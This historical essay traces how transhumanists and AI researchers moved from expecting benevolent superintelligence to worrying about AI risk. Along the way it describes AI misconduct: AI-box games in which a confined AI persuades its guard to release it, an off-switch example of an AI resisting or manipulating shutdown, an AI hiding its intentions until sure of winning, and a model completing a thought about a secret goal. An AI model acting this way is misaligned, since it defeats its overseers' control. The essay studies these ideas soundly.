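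Yudkowsky's warning about badly chosen values was sound, and he repeated it for much of his later career, but it also applied to his own plan. A programmer who tells an AI to seek "correct" moral answers has to specify what makes an answer correct, which is at least as hard as defining "human", and then make the AI act on the answers it finds. Yudkowsky's AI therefore needed a built-in moral drive as much as Bostrom's did. He never explained why the wicked and intelligent humans in Bostrom's example had failed to follow the truth, or why a machine would do better.

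### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in September 2008. He refers to his younger selves by year, such as "Eliezer1997", and criticizes them more harshly than most of his opponents did. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs his 1997 argument that building a superintelligence is the right thing to do.

The argument uses expected value, in which each possible result counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose there is a chance *p* that life has a real meaning. If it does, building a superintelligence is worth *V* and the best alternative is worth *W*. If life has no meaning, every choice is worth zero. The two options are then worth

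*pV* + (1 − *p*) × 0 and *pW* + (1 − *p*) × 0,

so building is better whenever *V* is greater than *W*, however small *p* is. Yudkowsky thought *V* was greater because humans had failed to discover the meaning of life and a superintelligence might succeed. He concluded that he could ignore the possibility that life was meaningless.

In 2008 he found many faults in this reasoning. One was his belief that any mind that worked out what it should do would be motivated to do it. He had assumed, without noticing, that whatever argument could compel every mind would also be what humans mean by "right".

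Another weakness, which Yudkowsky noticed first, was that the argument assigned zero value to every outcome if life is meaningless. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled wondering in 2000 whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even then. Suppose life has an even chance of being meaningful, and building the machine gains 10 if it is. If life is meaningless, the machine has no reason to spare anybody, and people count their own deaths as a loss of 100. With a zero for the meaningless case, building the machine is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If people's wish to live counts, it is worth 5 − (0.5 × 100) = −45.

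Yudkowsky did not want Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, to help with something he would regret. Atkins would presumably rather not die, whatever the truth about morality, and others who felt the same way would have a reason to oppose the project. So Yudkowsky began to consider what "fallback morality" he could write into an AI in case pure logic gave it no motives.

Yudkowsky gave an early sign of this on 5 September 2000, when he told Zero Powers that an AI whose ultimate goals were all arbitrary should do what we ask for lack of anything better. In the same email he wrote that arbitrary goals seemed to be "the default scenario". That is hard to reconcile with *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, in which he recalled that even in 2001 he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that life was meaningless. He may have changed his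 mind more than once, or have meant in 2000 only that arbitrary goals were the case to plan for. The email is better evidence of what he thought that September, since he warned readers in 2008 that he could not bear to reread his old writing and was unsure of the order and years of events.

By his own account, he had not yet given up the old hope when he published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. The fallback made it easier to give up, because he could admit a 10% chance that he was wrong, and later a 20% chance, without feeling that everything was lost. He later thought this had also slowed him down, because many small admissions never forced him to reconsider his plans. He still meant to start programming as soon as the Institute had the money.

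On 23 June 2002, partway through this change, Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the problem was to find a method that would lead any team's AI to a Friendliness based on people's own wishes, or to something better, whatever its programmers had believed at the start. He still wanted the AI to get beyond its makers' opinions, but he no longer expected intelligence alone to achieve this. He thought the programmers would have to give the AI an understanding of how people argue about morality.

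In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted on 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky dated the final break to late 2002. The introduction to *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* on the Alignment Forum puts it in 2003. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he changed his mind because of a science fiction story that he never finished. He had been thinking of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, one with foresight and the other blind. His story needed a third thing, a physical effect that produced certain outcomes without thinking or evolving. With three things to compare, he started to look for what they had in common.

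His answer was that each is an optimization process, which pushes the future into a small range of possible outcomes. Knowing how powerful such a process is isn't enough to determine which outcomes it will produce. In an AI, one part predicts the results of each action and another part scores them. If programmers change how the results are scored but leave the predictions alone, the AI will pursue something else just as skilfully.

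Yudkowsky then reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. As far as he could make sense of it, the AI would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. Presumably it would have gone on preparing for a goal it never found.

Yudkowsky changed his mind while trying to work out how to write a morality into a program, not because any machine had misbehaved. He found nothing in his old answer that he could program. Bostrom had told him in 1998 that recognising the good and wanting it were separate, and Yudkowsky took about four years to agree. The two men later co-wrote a paper, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which includes a section on keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence.

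### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) gave the point its standard form in the journal article *The Superintelligent Will*, calling it the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, like the axes of a graph. Here intelligence is one axis and final goals are the other, and possible minds can lie almost anywhere on the graph. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or about calculating the decimal places of pi.

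Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not wisdom. He included the words "more or less" because he accepted that some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or would not last. For example, a very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold complicated goals, and a brilliant mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay brilliant for long.

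The thesis gets some support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every moral truth without being moved to act on any of them. Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own. An AI might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

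Bostrom also separated intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense some philosophers use. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man might still be excellent at planning, such as scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

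The same distinction lets Bostrom accept much of what Yudkowsky had believed in 1997. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it needs to understand them. Yudkowsky's later version of the thesis is stronger. It includes "moral internalism is false", in a list of claims that Caplan (2016) quotes and answers. Moral internalism is roughly the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Bostrom's version can be true even if moral internalism is true.

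The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely builders are to produce a bad one. Bostrom noted that a superintelligence can still be predictable if the thesis is true. If its designers are competent, people can predict that it will pursue the goal they gave it, and an upload may keep the motives of the person copied. He also thought that a simple goal such as calculating pi would probably be easier to build in than human values, but this is a separate claim about engineering, which someone who accepts the thesis can reject.

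In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky (2008) had defended the central idea with a thought experiment. He imagined a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at the crucial moment and changes the output to −3 volts. This second mind will reject the argument, however good it is. Yudkowsky wrote that he himself, in 1996, had been among those who hoped a free AI would arrive at virtue by itself.

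The little grey man could also make a mind reject arithmetic, and nobody thinks this makes arithmetic a matter of opinion. A moral realist, who believes in objective moral truths, can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky said about the transistor. The realist's best reply is that a mind that rejects arithmetic will achieve little. An AI has to be good at arithmetic to become superintelligent, and perhaps it has to be good at ethics too. But arithmetic is useful for nearly every goal, including cruel ones. Anyone who expects intelligence to bring morality has to show that a mind without morality would also achieve little.

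One reader, who admitted to being "a moral realist at heart", suggested giving an AI a lot of information about what humans consider right and wrong, then letting it work out who was correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would be running while the AI made that judgement, and where the code would come from. The reader answered that if people already knew this, the AI would not be more intelligent than they were. That is a fair answer about the details of the AI's reasoning, since the programmers of a chess computer cannot predict its moves. But they do have to define checkmate, and the reader had not said what would count as getting ethics right.

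The reader also objected to building AIs like Steve Omohundro's chess robot, because a machine that protects its goals can never change its mind about an ethical question. This is a real drawback of fixing a machine's values in advance. If people had fixed the values of 1700 in a superintelligence, slavery would have been very hard to abolish.

### Lincoln Cannon and David Pearce

Some transhumanists continued to think that intelligence and benevolence go together in the long run. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, wrote the essay *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) in reply to a talk by Joshua Fox. He agreed with Fox that people should not assume a superintelligence will be kind and should work carefully to make it so, but he disagreed with some of Fox's reasons.

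Fox had pointed to horses as an example of creatures too weak to make humans treat them well. Cannon answered that the animal rights movement was gaining influence. The movement is a good example of power and concern growing together, but its members started out with evolved sympathy, which they extended to animals. An AI could do the same only if it also started out with some sympathy.

Cannon also doubted that a machine with a simple goal, such as winning at chess, winning wars, making money or curing cancer, could achieve it after wiping out the context that makes it possible. He questioned whether such a self-defeating machine would really be superintelligent. The argument works quite well for money, which is worthless if nobody is left to accept it. It is less convincing for chess, which a machine can play against itself, and even less so for cancer, because killing all the patients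 would also eliminate the disease.

He noted that humans and even existing programs have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the situation, and he asked whether an inflexible mind could count as superintelligent. Bostrom's article partly answers this by describing several cases in which an intelligent agent would change even its final goals. For example, it might make a lasting commitment to keep its promises, and let others inspect it, so that they would trade with it. Such changes make the agent more flexible, but it chooses them because they serve its existing goals, which may have nothing to do with benevolence.

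Cannon's main argument was about survival. He suspected that a civilisation cannot live long enough to become posthuman unless it becomes more benevolent as it becomes more powerful, and that the same evolutionary pressures would act on a superintelligence. This is plausible where many rivals have weapons that could destroy them all, but a single superintelligence with no rivals would not face that pressure. Even if a malevolent or indifferent superintelligence could not survive for long, it might still kill everybody within a week.

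David Pearce, a British philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, has defended a different link between intelligence and morality. He argues that a complete superintelligence would understand what other creatures' experiences feel like to them. Someone in agony needs no further argument for wanting it to stop, and Pearce thinks a mind that grasped another creature's agony just as vividly would want to stop that too. In his view, a machine devoted to making paperclips would be ignorant of something important.

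Pearce may be right that a machine that feels nothing would lack some knowledge. But it might not need that knowledge to achieve its goals, since it could predict what people in pain will do without feeling pain. Bostrom could call the machine superintelligent and Pearce could refuse to, but the label would not change how dangerous it is. Pearce does not expect digital computers to become conscious, so his argument offers more hope about enhanced humans than about AI.

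Even a superintelligence with the morality Pearce describes might not leave people as they are. He wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world, and a machine that shared this aim might alter people's brains without their consent. Bostrom foresaw this kind of conflict in 1998, when he asked for kindness to humans as well as morality.

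## Why did opinion in the field change?

In about 2002, Yudkowsky stopped believing that a superintelligence would become good by itself, and over the next twenty years many people who worked on AI came to share some of his worry. It is hard to say how many of them had ever agreed with the early optimists, because pollsters asked when superintelligence would arrive and whether its effects would be good, but apparently never asked whether machines would have human feelings.

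The evidence concerns three partly overlapping groups: transhumanists, AI safety researchers (who try to prevent AI from doing serious harm) and AI researchers in general. Arguments seem to have persuaded some early transhumanists to change their minds. For AI researchers in general, the success of AI systems probably mattered more than arguments.

### What the surveys found

In January 2008, the World Transhumanist Association published its third survey of members. Reynolds (2008) reported in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that only 46% agreed that humans and posthumans would be able to "coexist in one society and polity". Reynolds, a critic of the movement, took this to mean that most members expected serious conflict. But some of those who didn't agree may just have been unsure, and posthumans include enhanced people as well as machines.

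In July 2012, 818 people answered an online survey paid for by Terasem, a transhumanist organisation. One question was "What do you predict in the next 50-100 years?" Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reports that 56.5% chose accelerating progress followed by the Singularity, while 3.7% chose human extinction. The organisers found many respondents through friends' social media accounts, so the sample is not representative. The answers add up to about 100%, which suggests that people could choose only one. If so, anyone who expected the Singularity to cause human extinction had to pick one of those two answers.

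In 2013, James Hughes surveyed the audience of his think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Almost half supported both transhumanism and "singularitarianism", but a third of the transhumanists were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) warned that supporters did not necessarily think the Singularity would be good. Transhumanists were divided, but nobody asked them the same question about AI both early enough and late enough to measure a change in their views.

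AI safety researchers were much more worried, as their choice of work would suggest. In 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, asking how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer among the 44 who replied was 30% (Bensinger, 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). He cautioned that people's views might have affected whether they replied.

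By early 2026, some leaders in AI safety were at least as concerned about what people would do with AI as about what AI itself would do. At a summit on existential security, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more effort on preventing humans from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards devoting less to the danger of AI itself taking over, mainly because of those who expected human-level AI later.

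For AI researchers in general, the record starts with a poll that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked what long-run effect human-level machine intelligence would have on humanity, and respondents divided 100% among five answers ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2014) reports that the 170 participants gave an average of 18% to catastrophe and 13% to "on balance bad". People often repeat the 18% as the share of experts who expected a catastrophe, but it is the average probability that respondents assigned to one.

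Some of those 170 came from conferences on general AI and its philosophy, where people were unusually interested in such questions. Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017) considered a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues a better cross-section. Grace's team invited 1,634 researchers from major conferences, and about 350 replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports how respondents each divided their probability among outcomes for humanity. The median for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%.

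That same year Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of a leading AI society when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who answered, none said within 10 years, six said in 10 to 25 years, 54 said in more than 25 years and 20 said never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat, but he had only asked when it would come. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was worried about superintelligence even though he had answered "more than 25 years".

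In a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers, published in January 2024, the median respondent again gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. Even if the survey was unbiased, it gives no sign that the typical researcher had become more pessimistic since 2016.

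Researchers did come to see the subject as more important. About half of those in the 2016 survey wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that about two thirds did in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone who has always put the chance of disaster at 5% may give it much more attention once the AI that could cause it seems likely to be built.

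### Did the objections persuade people?

Some early transhumanists changed their minds after thinking about the arguments, including Yudkowsky and the SL4 member who later wrote a memoir of the list. Yudkowsky also tried a demonstration. In March 2002, he played a confined AI in a typed conversation with Nathan Russell, who was supposed to keep it locked up but let it out. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records the same result with David McFadzean in July 2002 and Carl Shulman in August 2005.

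These games bear on Yudkowsky's dispute with Lorrey over whether an AI could talk its way past a guard. They show that a clever human could sometimes do it, although Yudkowsky later reported losing two other games. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge how he won.

The objections also became more precise. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how writers in the 2000s began to treat an AI as an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected value. This made it possible to study some of the difficulties without making claims about evolution or human nature. One example, from Nate Soares and colleagues, is an AI with an off switch.

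Suppose an AI expects 10 units of value from finishing its task. If being switched off is worth 2, it will try to stop people from pressing the switch, and if it is worth 15, it will try to make them press it. Setting the value at exactly 10 also fails, because the AI could take a gamble with an even chance of producing 20 or nothing, and get itself switched off whenever the gamble fails. That is worth (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 10) = 15, which is more than the 10 it would get from doing the task safely.

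Anyone building such an agent faces this problem, and a computer scientist can work on it without accepting any of Yudkowsky's forecasts. But few AI researchers seem to have become concerned because of arguments like this. Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence, although most thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. In the 2024 survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. A single survey cannot show whether studying the arguments persuades people or whether people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

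### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Several people who knew the arguments well rejected the conclusion. In an October 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Ben Goertzel complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and still had to put the case together himself.

Goertzel's version of the argument was roughly that an advanced AI built without a provably Friendly design will probably become superhuman very quickly, and that its design will probably be one of the great majority that do not fit well with human values, which are complex and fragile. It would then fail to make people happy or keep them alive. Goertzel thought this conclusion followed from the premises, which he did not accept.

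He also questioned the demand for proof. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only if certain assumptions hold, so somebody has to decide whether they are reasonable. He asked whether that would be most of the world's scientists or the Singularity Institute itself. This is a strong objection to requiring a proof before anyone builds anything, though an engineer who cannot prove that a bridge is safe still has to give some reason for thinking it is.

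One reader replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about values. The main worry was that programmers would underestimate how complicated it was to give an AI roughly human values and so fail to do it in the first place, not that an AI with such values would drift away from them. Another reader could not see why Goertzel was not alarmed, given that he found it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value. But Goertzel had agreed that the risks were significant, and denied only that going ahead without a proof would probably lead to disaster.

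Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, discussed the disagreement with Goertzel in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins with what they agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course.

The complaint that there was no argument to answer continued after this exchange. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that the AI safety community still had "no standard argument to respond to", only a central figure in Yudkowsky. The three run Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the matter. Even so, the repeated complaint is odd, because Bostrom had published a book of the arguments eleven years earlier.

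### Loosemore's nanny

Richard Loosemore, who taught at Wells College, thought the best-known AI disaster stories made no sense. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he considered an AI that is told to make people happy and decides to put everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure.

A machine capable of doing this would know that people objected, that its instructions were an imperfect attempt to say what its programmers wanted, and that its own reasoning could go wrong. A sensible thinker who reaches a conclusion that conflicts with almost everything else they know suspects a mistake, but the AI in the story never does. Loosemore called this flaw the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argued that a machine with it would either be too unreliable to become superintelligent or notice the flaw and redesign itself, probably becoming safer.

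The most common reply, which resembled Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard, was that an AI can doubt its logic without regarding its goal as something that might be mistaken. Another critic said the dopamine drip was only an illustration, and that engineers who ruled it out would still face many other failures they had not thought of.

In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Loosemore answered that Steve Omohundro had readily agreed, at the workshop where Loosemore presented the paper, that the kinds of AI under discussion did embody the doctrine. Loosemore had in mind a different design, which he called swarm relaxation. In it, a great many weak constraints would settle into a balance, so no single statement of a goal could override everything else the machine knew.

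This is a good reason not to assume that every AI will have a single explicit goal and pursue it whatever the consequences. But a balance among thousands of constraints will favour people only if enough of the constraints do, and somebody would still have to build or train those constraints into the machine.

### Caplan's answer

Bryan Caplan accepted more of Yudkowsky's case but still was not alarmed. In 2016, Yudkowsky asked Caplan which of four statements he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He also accepted instrumental convergence, as part of which Yudkowsky predicted that an AI might hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

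He did not expect any AI to become vastly more capable in a short time, and thought Robin Hanson had won the debate on that question. He also thought that AI being "not automatically nice" was not much of a reason to worry, since humanity is not automatically nice either. He wrote that Yudkowsky's conclusion required a stronger premise, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he was no more afraid of that than of the nasty governments that already exist.

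Caplan was right that being possible doesn't make something probable, but he had conceded a lot. A reader called John pointed out that instrumental convergence seems to imply that people could easily build a dangerous AI by accident, without any government's help. Another reader, Swami, thought the comparison with humanity failed, since people are nice to one another largely because they depend on one another, and a superintelligence might not depend on us.

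A third reader, mjgeddes, gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that "We've probably got nothing to worry about." Multiplying them assumes the statements are independent, but the fourth was supposed to follow from the other three. Even a 6% chance of disaster would be reason to worry.

Caplan was calm about AI largely because he expected progress to be slow. He said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars in ten years, when his younger son would be old enough to drive. Yudkowsky replied that he seemed to be planning for a timeline of 8 to 40 years. He added that he would be "pretty shocked" if life were still going on as usual two years after an AI passed an hour-long test of every human ability that conversation can reveal.

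### Newcomers

Opinion in a community can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a group has 100 members, 30 of whom are worried about AI. If 300 people join because they are interested in the danger, and 240 of them are worried, the worried share rises from 30% to 67.5%.

Opinion probably changed in part because newcomers learned about the subject from different sources. About 55% of those who answered the Terasem survey were under 30, so they were at most 12 years old when the Extropians held their first conference in 1994. Yudkowsky started writing on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and those posts became the basis of LessWrong. Readers who first encountered the subject there read objections to the optimists' arguments before the arguments themselves, and often read only the objections.

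Selection also affects who works in AI safety. People who think that advanced AI is centuries away, or certain to be kind, have little reason to spend a career making it safe. The worried answers to Bensinger's survey are therefore poor evidence that the arguments would persuade an average person. But selection among newcomers does not explain why the field's founders changed their minds, or why they were worth joining. Several of the original optimists also never left the field, and continued to disagree from outside the organisations that now did most of its work.

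Caution about AI could also come from within transhumanism. *Transhumanism and AI* argues that some transhumanists began to study extinction because all their hopes for the future would be lost if humanity died out. Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Declaration* calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks.

### Institutions and money

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, whose official mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It later concentrated on the dangers of AI instead. Timelines Wiki names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who had made their money in technology, as important early funders of the field. Bostrom brought the subject into a university in 2005 by founding the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

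In 2013, the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and sold the "Singularity" name to Singularity University. The next year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Burden et al. note that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016. It gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and $55 million to a new policy centre in Washington in 2019.

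This money paid for careers, conferences and research on one side of the argument, while nobody funded an institute to show that AI would be friendly. The money cannot explain the original change of mind, because Yudkowsky had changed his by about 2002 and most of the funding came more than ten years later. The optimists also had resources. Singularity University was well known, and Ray Kurzweil went to work at Google.

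Recent critics disagree about whether funding increases or reduces worry about AI. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) attributes the subject's arrival in the mainstream to what looked like a coordinated effort to publicise a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) complains that effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of the funding, has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. If Williams is right, the same institutions that spread the worry now have reasons to moderate it.

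### The machines changed

In 2000, both sides mostly imagined an AI that somebody would design. Yudkowsky expected to understand the parts of his seed AI, and Goertzel planned to inspect the internal workings of his infant AI. From 2012 onwards, large neural networks that nobody fully understood became the leading approach.

This weakened the case for optimists who expected builders to put kindness into machines, as Moravec did with his conditioning modules, because they had assumed that builders would know where to put it. It also made the subject urgent. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people could see for themselves that a machine could hold a conversation, and many began to expect human-level AI sooner. Calls for a pause followed within months.

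The timing of progress in AI fits the change of opinion among AI researchers better than the change among transhumanists. The main objections to the early optimism were in print by 2001, but most AI researchers ignored them until machines started to do impressive things. The most capable trained networks learn from human writing, which some people see as a reason to expect more human motives in them, so trained networks do not clearly support the pessimists' case.

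New technology also changed the mind of James Hughes, who had known the arguments for decades. He had spent fifteen years disagreeing with the bioethicist Nicholas Agar, who argued in 2010 that radically enhanced humans would become a hostile, alien ruling class. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still supports gradual, democratic human enhancement. But he now thinks Agar's argument is a strong one against creating "completely alien machine minds", which he accuses AI companies of trying to do.

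### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky met online to discuss AI without a moderator. All four were veterans of the Extropians list. Vita-More (2025) called them "four longtime friends with different views" in *AI and Human Change*, the invitation to the event.

The Human+ AI Project, which organised the event, was not neutral. It says on its page that Yudkowsky's metaphors "collapse possibility into inevitability". Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a self-declared member of the pro-AI camp, and Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary of the recording. The two accounts agree on the main positions.

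Yudkowsky held that any superintelligence whose makers cannot see how it works will kill everyone. He had once hoped for a clean design that people could understand, but said that watching how developers handled opaque systems had made him more pessimistic even about transparent ones. Max More did not see why many AIs with different training and under different pressures should all turn against people. He also considered the harm of waiting, since everyone alive is dying of old age and advanced AI might prevent that.

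Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as an AI with one goal would. He said that Bill Gates wants many different things but is not going to give you a billion dollars. This is a good reply to the idea that complicated goals are enough to make an AI kind, but a weaker reply to More's other suggestion, that AIs might make trade-offs or settle for a good enough result.

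Sandberg preferred the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which several imperfect safeguards cover gaps in one another. If each of four independent layers fails one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But a superintelligence trying to get past the safeguards would seek out their weaknesses, so the failures would not be random. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, but hoped that enough layers would be adequate for practical purposes.

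In these accounts, none of the four relied on a machine inheriting its makers' affection, though other early hopes survived. Vita-More wanted people to give some weight to the preferences machines express, arguing that trading partners stay when each leaves something for the other. The Mindplex writer still calls AIs "our mind children" and warns that machines we treat as slaves will find ways to free themselves.

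Yudkowsky had some hope for uploads because he thought that many humans start out friendly and that people can tell whether making one of them more intelligent has worked. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would alter one member of the group at a time and watch for changes. He did not think anyone could learn as much from a young AI that said the right things.

Yudkowsky told the others, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." Vita-More remarked that they were all good people who had known each other for decades and were still "not aligned". The Mindplex writer took this as a sign that people can live with some misalignment. The four old friends can, but none of them is powerful enough to do without the other three, whereas an advanced AI might not need people.

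## Do AI systems trained on human writing acquire human motives?

When Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that human motives do not appear in a machine by themselves, he and his opponents were mostly imagining a program that somebody would write. Developers instead make a language model by repeatedly adjusting a large neural network until it is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. That text is full of gratitude, jealousy and love, and a network that had not learned how jealous people talk would predict it less accurately. Training on text might therefore put human motives into a machine without anyone copying a brain. Lorrey came close to this idea in 2000, when he predicted that an AI with only human information to learn from would show human characteristics.

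Predicting what a jealous man will say is different from being jealous. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have tried to explain how a machine that learns to make such predictions could develop something like jealousy itself.

### From predicting text to playing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) divides the making of an AI assistant into two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network learns to continue any document it is given. In one of the paper's examples, a network at this stage completed a short story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. It learns to do the same for a huge range of real people, fictional people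 and fictional robots. The paper calls these characters personas.

A network that has only been through pre-training makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may write nine more, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore give it a script of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and have it write the Assistant's lines. In the second stage, post-training, they adjust the network to make these lines more helpful, accurate and harmless. Marks and colleagues think this stage mostly refines one of the characters the network can already simulate, rather than building a new mind. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Steven Byrnes.

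On this account, the network itself need not want anything, just as a reader can ask what Lady Macbeth wants without supposing that the book wants something. Unlike Lady Macbeth, the Assistant can act in the world, because developers connect its lines to email, computer code and bank accounts. If the Assistant is a vengeful character, it could harm people whether or not anything really feels vengeful.

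The account also suggests an answer to the question Lorrey's argument left open of whether an AI would study human feelings with detachment, like a biologist watching wolves, or build itself out of them. Pre-training is closer to the biologist's way of learning, since the network learns how all sorts of people behave without favoring any of them. Post-training then makes the system behave like one of those people, or a mixture of several.

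Marks and colleagues suggest treating each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a network starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer and gives a 1% chance to a malicious one. A conscientious programmer leaves a serious security hole in 2% of programs, and a malicious one in 80%. After one example in which the Assistant leaves a hole, the chance that it is malicious rises to

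(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 29%.

After a second example, the chance is about 94%. But if the user had asked for a program with a security hole, perhaps for a class on computer security, both programmers would have written one, and the chance would have stayed at 1%. The same lines of code can therefore teach the network very different things about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

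### Signs of human character

Current models behave in some human ways. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its play seemed to get worse when it did. Developers had no obvious reason to train a model to panic, so imitation of human writing is the more likely cause.

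Models also imitate fictional machines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it by writing that the goal was to make paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this. Warnings about dangerous AI often use a paperclip-making machine as an example, and models now learn from text that includes those warnings.

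Economists have tested language models with the games they use to measure human generosity. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A completely selfish player gives nothing. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei, Matthew Jackson and colleagues compared two versions of ChatGPT with tens of thousands of human players in this and several other games. Where the models' choices differed from typical human choices, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. This is weak evidence of generous motives, because descriptions of these games are common in books and articles, and a model loses nothing by giving away imaginary money.

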